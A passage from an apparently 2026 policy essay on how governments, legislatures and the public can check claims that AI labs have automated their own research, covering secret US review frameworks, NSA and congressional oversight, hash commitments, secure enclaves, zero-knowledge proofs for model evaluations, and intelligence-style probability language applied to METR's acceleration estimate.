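On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before the new process existed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the controls removed both models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July.

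These episodes show that a government can act within days without publishing its evidence. They also show why outsiders might not trust it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the action against Anthropic was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds". The administration was already in a dispute with the company, so Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A published threshold would have given outsiders at least one way to tell these motives apart, by asking whether the government also applied it to Anthropic's competitors.

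The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Axios' sources, it defined a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either phrase. It excluded open models, which anyone can download.

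A second *Scoop* from Axios (2026), published in September, reports that officials presented the final version of the definition at a meeting but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies are largely relying on memory. One source summed it up as the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". This secrecy goes well beyond protecting test questions. A company that can't reread the rules may misapply them, and outsiders can't hold the company or the government to them.

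*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of critics from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained of a "hidden, black-boxed evaluation framework". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The government does not seem to have publicly designated any model as covered.

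Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton previously headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. His task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and how the federal government should respond. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. None of these reported duties requires it to decide whether AI research automation has crossed a threshold.

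No government appears to have formally declared that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, though one could have made a classified finding without telling the public. The closest public step may be Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September. It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the order presents today's best systems as having outgrown the old term and asks for a proposed federal definition of the new one. Because the government adopted the new term before defining it, there was no threshold for any model to cross, and the order is not an official finding, though a reader could easily mistake it for one.

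A White House statement in December is a more ordinary example of a government asking for trust. Officials met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord on AI safety, and both sides repeated "the government's assessment" of what recent discoveries by AI companies meant for encryption. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the assessment was that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA's report mentions no evidence for this, and the wording leaves room for a slower or narrower threat.

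Congress may approach research automation differently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes. Such a rule would produce evidence that more people could use, whether or not a security agency also made its own determination.

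### Objections to the NSA's role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

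The director already has to consult several other officials, but this is a weak check because most of them work for the same president and none has to publish a disagreement. Defenders of the order can still cite that consultation as a reason not to add another layer of assessors, and can object that the extra layer would take time and give more people access to secrets. The research centres would be a better check, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the proposal does not address this weakness. They would probably catch a badly designed test but might hesitate to tell their main customer that its conclusion was wrong, whereas JASON could risk offending one sponsor because another was willing to take over.

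Both the Federation and Hickok criticise the lack of a public definition of a covered model. One reply is that companies would aim just below any published threshold, and adversaries would learn what worries the government. That justifies keeping the test questions and perhaps the exact pass mark secret, but not hiding which kind of ability counts or what happens to a model that has it. OpenAI publishes its thresholds for self-improvement while keeping some tests private, and the NSA could do the same.

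Hickok also complains about who can check the work. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. It gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and keeps records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine.

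The best reply is that the order doesn't need to provide for these checks. Congress can request a summary or ask GAO for an audit without the president's permission, and the freedom-of-information law already exempts properly classified records. But GAO has long struggled to get access to intelligence agencies, so an explicit instruction to cooperate would have helped. The framework is unclassified, so the exemption for classified records doesn't explain why the public can't read it. A summary of hacking tests might reveal what the NSA can detect, but a summary of a company's pace of progress would carry little of that risk.

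Hickok also objects to having an intelligence agency as the judge, since the NSA's mission and culture depend on secrecy. She would have preferred a public standard built on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body within NIST. The NSA's defenders can point to its unmatched experience with hacking, and can add that civilian testing was not especially open either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other leading companies. Still, the center published reports on models until June, when officials told it to pause them, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

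The argument from experience is much weaker for AI research automation. The NSA has spent decades breaking into and defending computers, but it has no comparable record of judging why an AI company's models are improving faster. It would have to rely on people from the companies or the small group of outside evaluators, so its determination would depend on much the same expertise as METR's, and fewer readers could question the result.

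Government secrecy also makes political motives harder to rule out. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that a president could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision.

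### What Congress can check in secret

Congress is the main outside check on American classified work. Its members can receive secrets without clearances, although their staff need them. The law requires the executive branch to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. Testing an American company's model may not count as an intelligence activity, but the committees that oversee the Defense Department can also question the NSA.

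A committee with access to the file could check, without any knowledge of machine learning, whether the NSA set its threshold before or after testing the model, whether analysts disagreed, and whether the public statement left out their doubts. It could also check for favouritism. If two companies' models had almost the same score and the NSA designated only one of them, the committee could demand an explanation for a discrepancy that outsiders could not notice without knowing the scores.

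Committees are much less able to check the technical judgement. They don't have the equipment to rerun the tests, and few of their staff could say whether faster progress came from better algorithms or from AI doing the research. Like Britain's special advocates, they can't show the file to an outside expert who might spot an error. They also can't find evidence that the agency never collected. If the NSA had only the scores a company chose to submit, even its full file would lack the most important data.

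Members who find a problem may also be unable to tell the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Senate has a procedure for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but has been extremely reluctant to use it. A committee's silence about an AI determination could therefore mean that it was satisfied, that it hadn't looked, or that it was worried and couldn't say so.

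Confidential company evidence is easier for Congress to use than classified material because secrecy laws don't restrict it. After METR's November report, some people called for Congress at least to see the unredacted version, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. A committee could request or subpoena that version from Anthropic, then state publicly whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusion, without publishing the methods Anthropic wanted to protect.

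A committee's endorsement is worth more when its members had a reason to look for mistakes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, as Lau and colleagues report, while Trump remains president. If a committee led by his opponents read the file and agreed with his administration's finding, their agreement would be better evidence than agreement from his own party. Their criticism would be less informative unless some Republicans on the committee joined in, since his opponents might have criticised him anyway.

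### Claims about foreign laboratories

A government might also announce that a foreign laboratory has automated much of its AI research. Companies and private reviewers could guess at this, but only a government is likely to be able to support the claim with intercepted messages, stolen documents or an informant on the staff. Interest in such evidence is growing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from the research institute RAND that urges the United States to develop tools for understanding the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad, including the computing power behind them.

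Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign laboratory's chief scientist tells a minister that AI agents now do most of the research. The scientist may be telling the truth, exaggerating to win a larger budget, or writing for the Americans, whom the laboratory suspects of listening. Satellite pictures could help analysts decide which. If the laboratory's models were improving twice as fast as before while its data centres grew at their usual rate, extra computing power would be a less likely cause of the speedup, much as METR concluded about Anthropic. But the pictures can't show how much of a data centre trains new models and how much serves customers.

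Nobody could check the claim against the laboratory's own records. Outsiders could test the models it had released, but not its newest models, which would be doing the research. A denial from the laboratory would be almost no evidence, because the laboratory would deny the claim whether or not it was true.

False alarms are a particular problem if crossings abroad are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a foreign laboratory has crossed the threshold, and that the government would announce a crossing 60% of the time if one had happened and 20% of the time if none had. Out of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a real crossing and produce 60 announcements, while the other 900 produce 180 false ones. An announcement should then raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of a crossing from 10% to only 25%. If careful checking cut the rate of false announcements from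 20% to 5%, there would be 45 of them, and the estimate would rise to 57%.

A government has several reasons to make such an announcement too readily. It could cite a foreign lead to argue for spending more on domestic laboratories or regulating them less. The public has also seen confident intelligence claims turn out wrong, as with Iraq's weapons. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies that would supply the evidence, but he also leads a task force meant to keep America ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal. He could still judge the evidence fairly, but outsiders would have more reason to believe him if the government also had a record of announcing when foreign laboratories were further behind than people feared.

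A government can publish part of its case without exposing its informants. It could cite commercial satellite pictures of a new data centre, or public records of chip purchases, and let outsiders estimate the laboratory's computing power. If their estimates matched the government's, the outsiders would have some reason to trust its other claims. The evidence about who or what was doing the research would probably still have to stay secret.

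## The case for claims that can be checked without disclosure

Outsiders who can check a government's satellite pictures still have to trust it about the evidence it keeps secret. Some computer scientists think mathematics and hardware could reduce how much outsiders must take on trust. A company would keep its evidence secret but publish something anyone could test, such as proof that a file has not changed since October or that a hidden model got a certain score. Outsiders would then rely much less on the honesty of the company, METR or the National Security Agency for that one fact.

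### Sealed commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. A company that publishes the hash of a document has therefore committed itself to that exact text without showing it. When the company releases the document, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published one.

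Suppose that on 1 November a laboratory writes down these invented results and publishes only the hash of the table.

| Model | Finished training | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 July | 171.2 |
| B | 2 September | 176.8 |
| C | 20 October | 183.5 |

If the laboratory later decides that 178 would be a more convenient score for Model C, the altered table won't match the hash.

However, a rival might be able to guess the table. If it knows the layout and the dates, and can guess each score to within five points, it has about 100 values to try for each model, or a million possible tables. A laptop can hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. The laboratory therefore adds a random 256-bit number to the file before hashing it. This number has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The laboratory keeps it secret until the table is released, then publishes both together.

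Anthropic already uses hash commitments for the software flaws its models find. When it described Claude Mythos Preview, it said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. By 2 November 2026 it had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger, one for each finding. It reveals the details of each finding when the time allowed for a fix runs out, and readers can then check them against its hash.

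The date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. The date proves nothing about timing unless an outsider saved a copy of the page. A laboratory making a declaration could fix this by printing the hash in a newspaper or sending it to a regulator. Even then, the hash would show only that the file existed by that day, so a laboratory that wanted its progress to look slower could wait three months before releasing the hash of a new model's scores.

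A company could also commit to three tables, showing accelerations of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3, and later open whichever suited it. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because withdrawn entries stay visible, so readers can count the unopened commitments.

Commitments would be especially easy to make for redacted reports. If Anthropic published the hash of a full report beside the redacted version, METR could confirm which text it had read, and a congressional committee that later obtained the report could check that it had the same one. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, and a hash would show whether anyone had edited it since.

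### Secure enclaves

A commitment can't show that the scores were true when the laboratory wrote them down. Somebody has to run the test, and both sides have something to hide. The laboratory doesn't want to hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and the tester doesn't want the laboratory to see the questions. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties that distrust each other can use one:

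1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise the chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of its software, and the chip signs the list of hashes. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. The laboratory and the tester each compare the hashes with those of software they have inspected. They also supply a fresh random number that the attestation must include, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
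4. If everything matches, the laboratory sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases only the result they agreed on, and shuts down.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that would let the public check a declaration. The enclave signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a permanent log, so the company can't later attach the score to a different model.

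*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Neither risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

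Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon enclaves that had no graphics chips. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the price on an ordinary graphics chip. They had to compress the model to make it fit, and it scored 51% on a general-knowledge test, against 59% for the uncompressed version running outside the enclave. A gap like this matters for a capability threshold because a company could have a genuine certificate for a score that understates what its model can do.

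Newer chips have removed most of the slowdown from using enclaves. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of 1% to 3% for well-configured models and 10% to 13% for training. They work for a company called Confidential.ai and did not test the enclaves' security.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside testers ran confidential questions on one of Google's Gemini Flash Lite models without seeing the weights, and Google could not see the questions. The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an auditing institute where Miles Brundage works. But Google had not replaced all of its proprietary code with open-source code, so AVERI could not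 inspect everything that ran. Google also ran the service that verified the attestation. Because of these two problems, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals*, AVERI still had to trust Google in a test of Google's own model. The trial showed that two organisations could carry out the procedure, but no scores were published, so the public learned nothing about the model's abilities.

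Enclaves also depend on the chip's secrets staying hidden. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, both disclosed in 2025, that extract secrets through a device inserted between a computer's memory and its slot. It notes that guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, which is reassuring for a customer worried about thieves but much less so when the organisation under suspicion owns the data centre. A test meant to catch a dishonest laboratory should therefore run in a building the laboratory doesn't control.

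An enclave could also help settle whether Anthropic was accelerating or only catching up with OpenAI. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They enter the balances into an enclave that outputs the answer and deletes everything else. Anthropic and OpenAI could similarly load their unreleased models into an enclave, run the same tests on all of them, and publish only how much each company's pace had changed. No reviewer would need to work at both companies, and neither company would see the other's scores. Both would have to agree to take part, though, and enter all their relevant models with the correct dates.

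### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true while revealing nothing else, and it doesn't require trust in a chip. Computer scientists invented the idea in the 1980s. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear disarmament, where inspectors must confirm that the warhead a country is dismantling is real, without learning how it works.

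The inspectors start with a reference warhead they believe is real, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The host country secretly preloads each of two detectors with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. If a spot on the warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host preloads 700 there to bring the total to 1,000. The inspectors choose at random which detector goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object awaiting dismantlement. If both objects are genuine, every spot reads 1,000, and the inspectors see what *ZKPs* (2020) describes as a flat grey image, which tells them nothing about the design.

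A host with a fake warhead could load one detector to match the fake. But half the time the inspectors would put that detector behind the real warhead, and they would see the mismatch. The host has a one in two chance of going undetected in one round, and about a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected in ten.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company can prove its model's test results. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights and turns the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that hold only if the calculation was done correctly. It then runs the model on a test and generates a proof for each output, showing that the weights behind the hash produced it. A further proof can combine these into a single score and hide the individual answers. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing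 the weights.

The proofs take a long time to make. For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one token, although checking the proof took under three seconds. At that rate, proving a 100-token answer one token at a time would take more than three days. The researchers concluded that the method was not yet usable for the most advanced models.

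Proving a model's computation has since become much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving a language model's work on about 4,000 tokens in 92 seconds, once the software had warmed up. But its developers have not yet built the part that makes the proof zero-knowledge, which a company with secret weights would need. For training, *VeriLoRA* (2025) gives proving times of two to four minutes for the main calculations in fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of similar size, but its times are totals of separately timed operations on synthetic data. For now, a company that wants to certify a leading model's score would have to use an enclave.

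### What remains unproved

A proof that Model C scored 183.5 doesn't show that the test measures research ability. South and colleagues concede that their certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The warhead inspectors have the same problem. They learn only that two objects match, so a dummy will pass if the reference warhead is also a dummy.

A company can also mislead people by proving only its favourable results. Trask and colleagues cite a leading laboratory that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best one. A cryptographic proof of that version's score would have been valid. To prevent this, the company would have to commit in advance to which models and tests would count, and someone would have to check that it hadn't run others elsewhere.

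The methods would work better for some evidence about AI research automation than for others.

| Evidence | What the methods could prove | What outsiders would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unreleased models | Which model got which score on which test | That the tests reflect research and no model is missing |
| Usage logs | That published totals follow from logs fixed on a certain date | That the logs are complete and the mix of tasks is comparable |
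| Staff surveys | That nobody changed the questions or first answers later | That the questions were fair and staff answered freely |
| Computing power and headcount | That the totals match sealed invoices and payroll records | That the records are genuine and complete |
| Records of who had which idea | That the notes existed by a certain date | That the notes credit the right person or model |
| A government's knowledge of foreign laboratories | That its report existed before the announcement | Almost everything about the source |

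Scores are the best fit because an enclave can produce them itself. Everything else in the table starts as a record made by people or company software, and if that record is false, cryptography can only protect it from later changes. If Anthropic had sealed the first answers from the 16 employees it surveyed, nobody could have altered them, but sealing them would not have changed the form, whose lowest option was "under 50%".

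Commitments may help most with records of ideas, which are now the hardest to use. A laboratory could hash its research notebooks and chat logs every evening with almost no effort. A reviewer who opened them two years later would know that nobody had since rewritten them to give AI more or less credit. The records would still miss ideas that nobody wrote down.

None of this can prove that AI caused an acceleration. Even if Anthropic proved every number that METR used, METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up would still be a guess, because it depends on how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, which nobody observed. A company could get closer by randomly choosing some projects to go without its newest models for two months and committing beforehand to how it would compare the results. This experiment would measure the effect on individual projects, though gains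 in one project often spread to others.

### Releasing the evidence on a fixed date

A company that never opens its commitment has proved very little. If the company promises to open it on a set date, everyone will notice a refusal, and the company can't wait until the evidence looks flattering or the public has lost interest.

The promise could improve declarations long before the date arrives, because managers who expect outsiders to read the evidence in 2028 have a reason to be careful in 2026. In the earlier illustration, a declaration raised belief from 30% to 63%. If the prospect of exposure cut the rate of false declarations from 20% to 10%, belief would rise to 77%. The effect would be weaker for a company about to sell shares, since it would benefit from an exaggeration immediately and face the consequences later, if at all.

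The date could be later for training methods than for old test scores, but someone outside the company should decide on any extension, or the company will delay every difficult release. An outsider should also hold a copy of the file and its random number, because otherwise nobody could open the commitment if the company lost them.

Even a strict disclosure date comes too late for an urgent decision. Suppose a company declares that AI now does most of its research and seals the evidence for two years. If its research is moving at twice the old pace, the company will make four normal years' progress before the public can read the evidence. A legislature that acts immediately may spend those two years enforcing unnecessary rules if the declaration is false, and one that waits for proof will lose the chance to act early if it is true. A legislature that can't wait needs someone it trusts to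 read the evidence now. The public can later use the hash to confirm that this person saw the same evidence it receives.

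## Whether intelligence-style confidence language informs outsiders

While the evidence stays sealed, a legislature can judge a declaration by little except its wording, which is often vague. METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately used the same word about exceeding a factor of 2, and the word also appears in the company's threshold. Nobody attached a number to it, so one reader could take it to mean 10% and another 60%. Intelligence agencies have had this problem for decades, and some now fix the meaning of each word in advance.

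### The American and British scales

In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior people responsible for the estimate, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed giving such words fixed ranges, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take 12 points.

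In a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, people broadly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers also consistently gave lower probabilities than the analysts did, so readers of an estimate tended to see less danger in it than its writers intended.

The current American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that is usually called ICD 203. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

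| American terms | American range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
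| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales differ most just below 50%. An American analyst can call a 44% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, including one at exactly 50%.

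Both countries rate analytic confidence separately from likelihood. Likelihood is how probable a judgement is, and analytic confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times and seen about 500 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone handed a bent coin by a stranger might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and should revise that estimate after seeing ten heads in a row.

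British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would raise their confidence. American agencies have applied different criteria, and ODNI lists similar considerations to the British ones but doesn't define the levels. It does forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a rule introduced after senior readers complained that the combination was confusing.

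A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments reports that only a tiny percentage of them used the ICD 203 framework. The writer also argues that no analyst can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. This is somewhat unfair, since only the scale's two end bands are that narrow. There is also evidence that finer judgements are useful. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to match common probability words, including those American analysts are told to use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

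### What METR's figure means on each scale

METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's benchmark scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR did not publish the probability that the true factor is 2 or more. The arithmetic below is an illustration, not METR's finding. It assumes that the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true factor, that 1.9 is the median, and that the distribution above the median is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve.

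1. The logarithm of 2.8 ÷ 1.9 is 0.388. On a bell curve the upper end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation is 0.388 ÷ 1.96 = 0.198.
2. The logarithm of 2 ÷ 1.9 is 0.051, which is 0.26 standard deviations above the middle.
3. About 40% of a bell curve lies above that point.

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and about a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Infobae reported in its headline that Anthropic's models were advancing at double their earlier speed, ETV Bharat reported development "around twice as quickly", and The Indian Express listed "Pace of progress has doubled" among its takeaways. These are fair descriptions of 1.9. But a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic passed a threshold set at 2 would take "has doubled" to mean that it did, when the interval makes it slightly more probable that it didn't.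 "Unlikely" could mislead just as badly, because someone who hears that Anthropic is unlikely to have doubled its pace may conclude that not much has happened.

The answer falls further if only the part due to AI counts, which can be measured in two ways. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively guessed, the overall factor would have to be 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to have doubled the old pace. It would have to be about 2.67 for Anthropic to be moving twice as fast as it would today without AI.

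| Claim | Overall factor needed | Chance | American term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace is at least 1.5 times the old one | 1.5 | About 97% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| The pace has at least doubled | 2 | About 40% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
| AI's contribution alone would have doubled it | 2.25 | About 20% | On the border of unlikely and very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
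| Anthropic is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI | 2.67 | About 4% | Almost no chance | Remote chance |

All four rows are based on the same interval, so a company could pick the claim that gave the impression it wanted, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", and be accurate each time. The scale defines the words but doesn't stop anyone from choosing a convenient question. Anthropic's threshold should therefore determine the question, though its wording is ambiguous and people could disagree about which row applies.

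These percentages also depend on METR's method being right. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. With the same relative spread around each estimate, the chance of a factor of at least 2 would range from well under 1% to about 97%. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4, which would make the chance about 4%. We would also expect a lower estimate if Anthropic had partly been catching up with its rivals.

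METR used no formal confidence rating, but under the British criteria "low" would be easier to defend than "moderate" for the claim about a factor of 2. METR's information came mostly from Anthropic, and Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or the company's systems. The result also varied with the method. The claim that Anthropic has sped up at all deserves more confidence, because even METR's lowest estimate is above 1.

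A company in Anthropic's position could put all this into four sentences:

> Since October 2025 our models' scores on the AECI have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. We think there is a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. We have low confidence in this estimate, because it is based on one year of data and the figure of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when we include other companies' models. If models that finish training by April 2027 bring our best estimate below 1.7, we will say so within a month.

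None of this would help a rival, since METR has already published the figures. A real declaration could be more informative than the example, because Anthropic has also seen the evidence it redacted. If that evidence led its analysts to say 60% instead of 40%, the public would learn that it raised the estimate without learning what it contained. The redacted evidence could also make the analysts less sure of any figure, and the confidence rating would show that.

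### How readers interpret the words

Readers often misinterpret probability words even when an official scale defines them. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has its own scale, and asked what probabilities the words meant. The answers varied widely and often fell outside the official ranges, even among readers who had the scale to refer to. Printing the range beside each word made the answers more accurate. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues published a larger study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numbers again helped.

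If outsiders read confidence terms as closer to 50% than the reviewer meant, calling a threshold crossing "very likely" would cause less alarm than intended, and calling it "very unlikely" would give less reassurance.

In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale with 924 people. Some saw only the probability words. Others could open a table of the official ranges, hover over a word to see its range, or read the range in brackets in the text. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. On average, 66% of those readers' answers matched the official range, compared with 32% for readers who saw only the words.

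That result matters for public bodies that explain their scale on a separate page. During the war in Ukraine, Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, has published regular assessments on Twitter using the yardstick's terms, and produced a graphic to explain them. Few people who see a short post will look for the graphic. A newspaper quoting a declaration is also unlikely to reprint a scale, though it may well keep a number in the sentence it quotes.

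In 2021, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin tested whether the words were needed at all by showing 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers alone conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone, and adding words to the numbers brought no benefit.

The UK Government prefers words to numbers because a figure such as 55% can look too precise when most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. That worry is sensible for judgements about a foreign leader's intentions, but it is a weak reason to avoid numbers for an acceleration factor, which an analyst calculates from test scores and publishes with an interval. There is less support for putting a number on AI's share of the speed-up, since METR's 80% was a rough guess, but readers still learn more from "about 80%, very uncertain" than from "mostly".

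Companies and agencies may also worry that admitting doubt will reduce trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one run on the BBC News website, and published the results in 2020. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. If that holds for AI companies, Anthropic would have lost little trust in August by publishing its estimate and range instead of "not yet by a factor of 2".

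### How confidence ratings affect decisions

The experiments on probability words provide little evidence about the second rating, confidence. Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that "confidence" mixes up three questions: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people's estimates would differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. They gave national security professionals descriptions of high-stakes decisions and varied these three factors. Each separately affected how the professionals judged the decision, so an analyst who combines them in the single word "low" omits information that readers would use.

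The same low-confidence rating can cover doubt that more data would reduce and doubt that it might not. If METR had low confidence in its factor of 1.9 because only a year of data follows the change in pace, three more months of scores would help, so a legislature might reasonably wait. If METR had low confidence because specialists who had seen all the evidence still couldn't agree on what it means, waiting three months might achieve nothing, and the legislature would have to decide despite the uncertainty. METR's report contains both kinds of doubt, since its team disagreed and its evidence was still arriving.

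Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Zeckhauser found in 2017 that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information, than those who received words. This counts against the common fear that numbers make leaders reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were bad at estimating. An AI company's staff would need practice, and feedback on earlier estimates, before anyone should rely on their numerical estimates.

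### The origin of COVID-19

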